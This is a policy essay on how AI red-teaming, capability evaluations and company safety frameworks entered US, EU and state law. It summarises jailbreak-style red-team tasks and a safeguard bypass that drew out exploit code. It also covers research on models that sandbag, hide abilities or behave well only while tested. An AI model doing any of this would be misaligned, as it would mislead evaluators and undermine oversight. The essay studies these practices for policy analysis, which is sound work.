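The White House promoted red-teaming in public before putting it into a legal text. In May 2023 it announced that companies would open their models to attack that August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Staff of the White House science office helped design the challenge, according to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023). Alan Mislove was the office's assistant director for data and democracy. The challenge drew on the office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles.

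At the event, 2,244 people sent more than 165,000 messages to models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* matches sample tasks to principles in the Blueprint. In one, participants had to persuade a model acting as a company's systems administrator to give them administrator rights. In another, they had to make a model claim to be a licensed therapist or financial consultant. Other tasks concerned political misinformation and demographic bias.

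Each participant had less than an hour, which favoured quick tricks over difficult attacks. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* explains that the contest also differed from a live hacking event, where participants report flaws to the vendor at once so that it can start fixing them. Mislove nevertheless thought the event showed that outside red-teaming could work on a large scale, but CyberScoop reported wide gaps in the models' safeguards and doubted that a red-teaming industry would be easy to build.

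Rumman Chowdhury carried the practice between a company, a nonprofit and Congress. At Twitter she directed work on machine learning accountability and helped launch a 2021 contest for finding bias in the company's algorithms. She then led Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that co-organised the DEF CON event. In June 2023 she testified at the House Science Committee hearing where RAND's Jason Matheny recommended red-teaming, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

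The companies made their voluntary commitments in July, between the announcement of the contest and the event itself. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, called them "a bridge to where we need to go", according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Most of the companies already did red-teaming internally, but now all of them agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not settle who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account.

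The July promises covered only models beyond the existing frontier, so a company well behind OpenAI could have signed and had nothing to test. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Without this change, the promise would probably not have applied to most of the new signatories, because they were not building the world's leading models.

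After Executive Order 14110 required NIST to write red-teaming guidelines, the agency asked the public for advice. IAPS (2024), a think tank, wanted outside testers to have the authority to choose the methods and scope of their tests, and enough money to do them properly. Ahmad and colleagues write that NIST's work drew partly on the methods of laboratories such as OpenAI. NIST's July 2024 guidance on generative AI describes red teams made up of the public, experts, both, or people working with AI tools, but does not prescribe any one type.

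European legislators required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing. Some of the people who later wrote the detailed rules had recommended the practice years before. The 2020 paper *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which Ahmad and colleagues cite, urged AI developers to run red-team exercises. Its many co-authors included Jack Clark, who later helped design the policy proposals in Anthropic's 2022 account, and Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung. Bengio was a chair and Anderljung a vice-chair of the groups that drafted the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They brought a long-held view to the job, but this does not show that either of them wrote the testing clauses. A separate group, chaired by Matthias Samwald, dealt with risk assessment.

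### The definitions compared

| Text | Who tests | Harms | Reporting | Action on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Company staff and outsiders, including independent experts | Weapons, hacking, tool use, self-replication, bias and other societal risks | Public reports on significant new models | None specified |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Usually a dedicated red team, often working with the developer | Any flaw, including harmful or discriminatory outputs | Confidential, for the largest models | None required |
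| EU AI Act, Article 55, 2024 | Provider's choice of internal or outside testers | Systemic risks | Provider must document the tests | Provider must reduce systemic risks |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Qualified internal teams and, with exceptions, independent outsiders | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies | To the AI Office before release | No release unless the company finds the risk acceptable |

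Requirements for outside testing weakened after July 2023 and then returned. The companies had promised to use independent experts, but the definition in the White House's order says only that red-teaming often happens "in collaboration with developers of AI". *Article 55* of the EU AI Act does not require outside testers either. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, in the preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate.

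Companies that sign the Code must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and must agree to protect confidential information. For most risks, the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for an evaluation. Evaluators should also get access, where appropriate, to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

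An outside tester may still have little control over the conclusions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement, apparently Google DeepMind's, in which outside organisations chose their own methods, but the company's experts then rated how severe the harms were and wrote the reports.

The Code also offers some protection after release, more than any of the three earlier texts does. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. Signatories normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

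The harms that red-teamers test for have changed too. Bias was prominent at DEF CON, and both the July commitments and the executive order mention discrimination. The Code's four named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must consider discrimination when they list other possible risks, but they have more room to decide that it does not qualify. A company could therefore do excellent work under the Code while testing very little of what most visitors to DEF CON tried.

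The duty to act on results is stronger in Europe. The executive order left companies free to release a model after a bad result, whereas signatories of the Code have promised not to release a model until they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for that judgment but have to justify them to the AI Office.

### Security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that policymakers have adopted the term "red-teaming" without agreeing on what it involves. They reviewed six exercises and 104 research papers. Some testers were experts who had months to work, some were crowdworkers who had less than an hour, and some were language models. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech or violent images, while just 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaking private information.

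Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red-teaming as an answer to every worry about safety "verges on security theater", meaning it reassures people more than it protects them. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises, and it was often impossible to tell whether a company had fixed the problems. None of the exercises led a company to withhold its model, and they suggest that internal teams may never recommend this because of conflicts of interest. Outsiders might recommend it but usually cannot enforce it.

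The point about withheld models is weaker than it sounds, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases through public reports and news stories, and a company that shelved a model after a bad test might not announce it. They acknowledge that red-teamers in all six cases found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They mainly object to relying on the word "red-teaming" in policy. To make the term more precise, they propose questions about the version tested, the threat, the team, its resources and who is responsible for fixes.

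Microsoft's red team replied with *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of its own work that acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about the practice. It recommends going beyond standard tests of the model by imitating real attacks on complete products, including the software around the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes the broader criticism that testers concentrate on technical flaws in models and neglect the wider critical thinking that military and security red teams practise.

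Both arguments are hard to reconcile with European law, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing "of the model". The Code covers models rather than products built on them, although signatories must consider software into which a model may reasonably be integrated. A provider can meet much of the testing duty without testing the customer-service system or coding tool where a flaw would do damage.

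Red-teaming has become somewhat more orderly. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), the 2024 DEF CON event was "less flashy and more procedural" than the 2023 one and simulated a realistic model evaluation instead of rewarding one-off prompts. The Code adds minimum expectations for staff, time and access. Article 55 calls for evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools", but researchers still lack a standard way to decide whether an attack succeeded.

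### What a regulator can conclude from a report

A documented attack that worked is good evidence of a flaw. If a report gives the prompts, the reply and the exact version of the model, a regulator can try the attack again and ask the company to fix the problem. The regulator can learn much less from a report of no successful attacks. Anthropic's 2022 data contained no successful requests for malicious code because nobody had asked for any. A list of areas the team did not test may be more useful to a regulator than a list of areas where it found nothing.

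Success rates are especially hard to interpret. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. They then applied eight common automated scoring methods to the same outputs from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. For one type of attack, a human reviewer found similar success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. One automated method gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which made Llama 3 look safer, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which made it look more dangerous.

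The second method had mostly flagged Llama 3's refusals to help make bombs or other weapons, apparently because the refusals mentioned weapons. The first had missed fake news and fake reviews. Only the gap that made Llama 3 look more dangerous was statistically significant after correction, and one person supplied all the human labels, so the study cannot establish which scoring method is best in general. But it gives regulators good reason to distrust comparisons of two companies' success rates unless both used the same attacks and scoring.

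A regulator should also be careful when a company claims to have fixed a flaw. Blocking the reported prompt may leave similar prompts working, so a retest needs new attacks. Models also change after release, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that earlier test results may no longer apply to the model people are using.

Even a thorough report cannot settle whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI accept this, writing that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks it uncovers. The AI Office can check whether a company followed its own criteria and justified them properly. If it thinks the criteria are too lenient, it will need evidence of how much harm the model could do, which a collection of successful attacks may not provide.

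## Capability evaluations

Red-teaming can show that a model fails, but regulators need capability evaluations to judge how much harm the failure could do. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, a classified evaluation determines which models the government asks to see early.

### How an evaluation works

Evaluators begin by choosing a threat, such as a criminal who uses a model to break into a company's network. They work out what the criminal would have to do and turn it into tasks that a model either completes or fails. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did this for *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published in March 2026. The institute's researchers built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking control of it. They estimated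 that a human expert would need about 14 hours to complete the attack.

Evaluators also have to give the model enough tools and tokens, or the test may understate its abilities. In the institute's test, each model could run commands inside the simulation and had a fixed budget of tokens for reasoning and trying things out. With 10 million tokens, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The best run completed 22 steps, equal to about six hours of the expert's work. In April the institute reported that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

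A score of 22 steps would be hard to interpret without the human estimate and the older models' scores. Even with them, the results don't show that a model could take over a well-protected company, because nobody was defending the simulated network.

For an evaluation to affect what a company does, someone also has to decide which result triggers action. The institute's study did not set a threshold, but Anthropic had one for a trial it ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used only the internet, while others also had the model with its safeguards removed. The internet group's plans scored 25% on average and the other group's scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. In its threat modelling, Anthropic treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as an acceptable risk and a ratio of 5 as a significant one. Opus 4's ratio was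 below 2.8, but Anthropic decided it could not rule out the danger and released the model under stricter protections.

The caution was sensible because each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

### From research to legal duty

ARC Evals, a small team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, did some of the earliest work of this kind. Paul Christiano, who founded the centre, and Beth Barnes, who led the team, had both worked at OpenAI. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and gather resources without human help. It found that GPT-4 could not. But OpenAI disclosed that the team had been unable to fine-tune the model and had not tested the final version.

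That August, ARC Evals published a larger study of four AI agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The agents attempted 12 tasks, including a phishing attack on a particular person, and completed only the easiest. The team became an independent organisation, METR, later that year.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors published in May 2023, turned this kind of testing into a general proposal. It distinguished "dangerous capability evaluations", which test what a model could do, from "alignment evaluations", which test what it would be inclined to do. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons and spreading without human control. Shevlane and his colleagues wanted developers to use the results when deciding whether to train a model, whether to release it, how to secure it and what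 to tell outsiders.

At least four people who wrote the paper later took official roles. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British institute and later the prime minister's adviser on AI. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung helped lead the drafting of the EU Code of Practice.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires both red-teaming and capability evaluation for models with systemic risk. Article 51 allows evaluation results to bring a model under these duties, although the presumption based on training compute has so far received far more attention. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and to demand the access it needs.

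The Code specifies details that Article 55 leaves open. Signatories must test a model thoroughly enough to get out of it what a realistic attacker could, for example by adding tools, giving it more computing power or fine-tuning it. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Evaluators had already found it hard to match what an attacker could get out of a model when they tested GPT-4, and two people who wrote the 2023 paper were among the Code's leading drafters. The case that specialists shaped the Code is therefore quite good. It is weaker for the Act, because by 2023 many people in industry and government were recommending tests of advanced models, so legislators did not need this paper to think of it.

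### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump's administration spent its first year removing federal AI safety rules. Its approach changed after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models in classified environments, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported.

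Outsiders influenced this order, as they had Biden's, but the best-documented intervention weakened it. The Next Web reported that an early, stricter draft included a mandatory 90-day review before release, and that Trump rejected the draft on 21 May over fears that it would weaken America's lead. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as the White House's AI czar in March, reportedly helped stop the draft and dropped his opposition once the review period was cut to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Companies also had input. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked closely with officials while they developed the approach.

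Section 3 of the published order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials. NIST, which houses CAISI, is consulted on section 3 as a whole but is not listed among those consulted on this decision.

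Companies cannot opt out of the assessment. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that only the later steps are voluntary, and that the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA would label models using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". In practice, the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model unless the developer provided it, so the compulsory assessment matters most for models already released.

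Under the order, a willing developer can ask whether a model it is still developing meets the definition, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to better secure critical infrastructure. The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to these partners, although some press accounts describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no date for public release and no minimum period of access, so a developer could offer two days and still be within its terms.

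The ban on licensing is also narrow. Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Section 5 preserves powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order therefore did not stop another department from restricting a model by other means, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
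|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Training compute above a published interim figure | Result on a classified benchmark |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyberattacks |
| What developers must do | Report training plans, security and red-team results | Nothing, though they can offer access |
| Who leads | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Who can check whether a model is covered | Anyone who knows its training compute | Officials with access to the benchmark |

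Measuring capability directly avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, since a small model that is good at hacking can still be covered. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon and not be covered.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warned that major developers might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It noted that the order provided no new money. The Brennan Center was more worried about staff. CISA had lost a third of its workforce and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury knew about threats to banks but had little expertise in AI. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was in dispute with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent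 over who should lead, and Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave.

### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

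The government did not publish the order, but the law firm Mayer Brown explained its legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department cited a 2018 export control law and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It treated using a model over the internet as an export, although three of its advisory opinions had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. Congress was considering a bill that would grant this power, which suggests some legislators thought the department lacked it. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

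Commerce had often sent private letters of this kind to chip companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but never one this broad.

The restriction followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

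Two judgments seem to have led to the restriction. Officials believed that the underlying model would be dangerous without its safeguards. Anthropic did not disagree, and describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials also believed that Amazon's method showed the safeguards could fail in a way that mattered. Anthropic disputed this, reporting that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

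Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described the capabilities in Amazon's report as "not cutting-edge". Comparing a model with others is a basic part of a capability evaluation, and the government has published nothing showing that officials did this before they acted.

The government's position is easier to defend as a precaution. If researchers could get past the safeguards within three days of release, someone might soon find a much more serious method, and a full evaluation would take time. CyberScoop reported that Amazon's findings had convinced officials that such methods were close to being found. That risk could justify a short pause while testers investigated, but it is a weaker reason for a worldwide licensing requirement with no stated criteria for lifting it.

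Commerce relaxed the restriction on 26 June, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

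Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was their view of the old safeguards, the government's own testers gave little support to the original restriction.

The episode changed what "voluntary" meant for other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported the request. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside its evaluators and computing power for its tests. A company that had just seen a competitor lose its best product for over two weeks would have found the government's requests hard to refuse, whatever section 3(c) of the order provided about licensing.

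### After the August deadline

The order's 60-day deadline fell on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, still described the text as a draft and wrote that it was unclear whether it was final.

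Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies that were not invited did not learn what the framework contained. The order does not require the White House to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said that a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log their access. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release.

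The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards later, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. Testing before release is therefore most useful for open models. The administration may have thought that review would slow American open models while Chinese ones continued to appear, or it may have responded to lobbying. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of open models, had met Trump the week before the meeting.

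There is little evidence that the system is working. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to frontier developers. As Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted, Kosiba did not say whether any company had provided an unreleased model, and NSA access could mean several things, including ordinary use of a company's service. Google said in July that it had given the government a cybersecurity model before release, but the framework was not yet complete.

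*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That description fits the pressure on companies better than the order's text. A real licensing system would have a published test, a deadline for the decision and usually a way to appeal.

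### Whether test results can carry legal weight

As with red-teaming, a success is much better evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. A model that fails to take over a simulated network may have had too little time or the wrong tools. If a law had set its limit at 12 completed steps, a model that averaged 9.8 with 10 million tokens in the British institute's tests could have stayed under the limit, but the same model might have exceeded it with 100 million.

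Regulators can reduce this problem by fixing the amount of effort in advance or by tying it to the resources of a realistic attacker, as the EU Code does. Either approach makes results more comparable, but later tests are still needed because tools improve and attackers' resources can grow. A negative result is best treated as valid only for the version tested, the level of effort used and the date of the test.

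Models may also detect that they are being tested. This is a serious problem for tests of how a model tends to behave, since a model that detects a test can behave well until it is over. It matters less for capability tests, because detecting the test changes the result only if the model also deliberately underperforms.

However, models can hide abilities. *AI Sandbagging*, a 2024 paper by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, showed that researchers could prompt or train models to do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while still scoring normally on other questions. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, from the same year, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide abilities, then found that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to recover them. Evaluators can use this method only if the developer lets them fine-tune the model,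 and OpenAI did not let ARC Evals fine-tune GPT-4. A legal right to this kind of access would help evaluators more than better questions would.

Secrecy is a harder problem for the American order. It makes sense to classify the test itself, because developers could train their models on published questions and detailed cyber tasks might help attackers. But these reasons apply much less to the procedure, the testers' qualifications or the way a company can dispute a result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. Its proposal to use federally funded research centres as assessors would allow independent checking without publishing the test.

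*CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cites reports that CAISI has had to stop publishing its test findings, so outsiders may soon have even less to compare the NSA's judgments with. Courts can examine classified evidence in private, but under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that wanted to contest its designation would need another legal basis.

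Even with more careful testing, officials would have to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to justify action. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, told Cybersecurity Dive that capability assessments "are only as good as the threat models behind them". The central question in the June dispute was similar, because there was no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is.

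Anthropic is now drafting a scale for scoring bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easy it is to find. The criteria are sensible, and a regulator could apply them to evidence from any company. If Anthropic's tests were right, the bypass Amazon discovered would have scored low on the first criterion. If the government adopted the scale, it would be judging future cases by criteria that the restricted company had helped to write, and under which that company's own model would probably have stayed on the market.

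## Company safety frameworks in law

California, New York and the European Union now expect large AI developers to have safety frameworks, the first of which was a policy Anthropic published in September 2023. If governments adopted Anthropic's draft scale for scoring bypasses, another company document would become part of public rules.

### The first frameworks

METR, the testing group that began as ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas.

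The two policies used different labels but had the same four parts: levels of dangerous capability, tests for whether a model had reached them, safeguards required at each level, and conditions for stopping. For example, if tests showed that a model could help a science graduate make a biological weapon, the company would have to add certain security measures and limits on use before releasing it. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI promised to release only models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any that still rated critical.

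A safety framework requires a company to decide what it would do about a dangerous model before it has one to sell. But the company also sets the risk thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy.

### From Seoul to the statute books

The British government helped make these policies an expectation for the whole industry. It asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

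Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, just before the deadline. METR eventually counted twelve companies with frameworks, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The commitments had no penalties, but they gave legislators a common format to work from.

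| | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU Code of Practice (2025) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Framework with thresholds for intolerable risk | Framework, plus a report on each model | Framework covering ten topics | Same framework as SB 53 |
| Publish | Framework | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Framework, plus a report on each new model | Same as SB 53 |
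| Follow | Own framework, by promise only | Own framework and the Code's measures | Own framework | Own framework |
| Report | Progress, in public | Framework and model reports to the AI Office; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Enforcer | Nobody | European Commission, through the AI Office | State attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
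| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU can fine companies for breaking the AI Act, but not for breaking the Code. Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but both must still meet the Act's obligations. The AI Office can already enforce these obligations for new models and will be able to do so for older models from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

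In Europe, developers show the regulator nearly everything but publish at most a summary. California relies much more on publication, though SB 53 lets a large developer redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. No state official has to approve the original framework or the revised one.

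SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

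The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have given the state attorney general access to each company's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It would also have set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq. Governor Kathy Hochul made her approval conditional on amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, the law firm Davis Polk reported. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

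One important remaining difference is that New York's new office can make rules, so officials could add detail the legislature left out (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### One clause in three texts

All of these documents include a duty to define levels of risk, but the wording becomes much less specific between the company's framework and the California statute.

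The third major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. For this threshold, the company lists the protections it plans to keep in place, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

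The EU Code requires signatories to define tiers for each of the four named risks, but doesn't describe any particular capability level itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, a signatory can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The unreached tier is useful because it makes a company plan for a more dangerous model before building one.

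SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer", which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The developer sets its own thresholds, and one could be enough to comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), confirms that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

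Anthropic's weapons threshold, as written, would probably satisfy California's SB 53 if the company also described how it assessed models against the threshold. The Code would require a measurement to support the phrase "significantly help", such as the ratio of test scores that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. SB 53 adds a penalty for ignoring the threshold, which the original policy lacked, but sets no minimum standard for where the threshold should be.

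The Code has in turn begun to shape company policies. In August 2025, METR (2025) released a free template for a safety framework, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter and partly on METR's survey of existing company policies. A developer with no safety staff could copy much of the template's structure.

### The drafters in Brussels

The title page of the Code's safety chapter lists nine people, a chair and two vice-chairs for each of three working groups. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on company governance, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

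Two of the nine had worked on AI for the British government. Rajkumar had advised the technology secretary and helped found Britain's AI Safety Institute, and Zacherl had worked at the institute. They would have known the thinking behind the Seoul commitments well. The Code has the same central idea, that a company should set its limits in advance and not go ahead if it cannot stay within them. But the commitments were public and most major developers had signed them, so the drafters could have taken the idea from the commitments without help from former British officials.

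The influence of AI Office staff is harder to assess. They organised the drafting and now supervise the companies that signed, but the title page names none of them. Outsiders can't easily tell which changes between drafts came from the chairs, from officials or from the companies that commented. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for the code, described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", ASIS reported. She meant this as a reason for companies to sign.

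### The drafters in Sacramento and Albany

California's public documents show how one expert recommendation reached legislators and was later dropped. Governor Gavin Newsom set up his expert working group after he vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's earlier and much stricter bill. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach that included third-party assessments, but did not endorse a particular bill.

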